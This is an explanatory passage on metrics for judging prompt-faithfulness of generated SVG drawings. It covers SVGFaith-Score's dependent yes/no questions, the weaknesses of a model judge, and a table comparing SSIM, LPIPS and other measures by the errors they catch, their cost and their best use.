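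The model judge's low score on real drawings comes mostly from ties. It graded each picture from 1 to 5 and gave both drawings the same grade in 17.9% of pairs. When the grades differed, it was right 91.8% of the time. A coarse scale therefore works poorly for choosing between two similar drafts, even if the judge recognises clear errors.

SVGFaith-Score was the only measure with at least 89% accuracy on every kind of deliberate error. It splits the prompt into yes-or-no questions and uses a vision model's probability of "yes" as the score q for each one. If a question depends on another, a low score on the first reduces the second. For "a red apple", suppose the model gives 0.2 for the presence of an apple and 0.9 for its being red. The second score becomes

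0.9 · (1 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.54

The final score is the average over all questions, each about part of the prompt. Replacing them with a single question about the whole prompt lowered accuracy on real drawings from 88.0% to 85.0% when score differences of 0.01 or less counted as ties.

The method has a weakness with strong drawing systems, and many users need a metric to choose among the best systems. In 31 pairs, people preferred another drawing to one by Claude Opus 4.6. SVGFaith-Score rated the preferred drawing higher in 16 of these pairs, lower in 9 and nearly the same in 6. The model judge chose the preferred drawing in only 6 and gave a tie in 21. The sample is small, and Liang and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of Claude's drawing style from the difficulty of the pairs.

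*SVGFaith* tests whether pictures match a prompt without using a reference image, so it doesn't include SSIM or LPIPS, which need one. Its design would still suit them well. An evaluator could edit the code for a reference chart to make two versions, one with a harmless change, such as a new font, and one with a harmful change, such as two swapped labels. A useful metric should score the harmless version as closer to the reference. Repeating this for several kinds of error would show which ones the metric reliably detects.

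### Matching the measure to the error

SSIM and LPIPS remain the better choice when only one picture is correct and only the tested change can alter the pixels. SSIM is suited to checking that a new software version still draws an old script the same way, or that an edit left the rest of a chart untouched. LPIPS is suited to comparing renderings of the same scene from the same camera, where differences in texture and shape matter more than exact pixel values. Both can also score millions of training examples with little compute. For other tasks, the table shows what each measure adds and what it does not check.

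| Measure | Errors it detects | Errors it often misses | Cost | Repeatability | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM | Changed edges and patterns at a fixed position | Small labels on a blank page, colours with the same grey level | Very low | Exact with the same program and settings | Regression tests, unedited parts of a picture |
| LPIPS | Differences in texture, shape and colour | Wrong numbers, small text | Low, one pass through a small network | Nearly exact with the same backbone, version and image size | Renderings of one scene from a fixed camera |
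| Embedding similarity | Wrong objects, large differences in appearance | Numbers, text, exact position | Low to moderate, one pass through a larger network | Nearly exact with the same network | Ranking models over many varied tasks |
| Model judge with a rubric | Missing parts, wrong colours, wrong chart type | Small numerical errors, differences between similar drafts | High, one or more model calls per picture | Varies between runs and models | Prompts with several correct pictures |
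| Questions answered from the picture | Wrong facts that a question covers | Anything no question covers | Moderate, one short answer per question | Good with a fixed answering model | Whether a reader could get the right information |
| Comparison of specifications, elements or settings | Wrong data fields, values and positions | Overlapping labels, hidden objects | Little computation, but much work to write | Exact if no model is involved | Charts, web pages and scenes with accessible structure |
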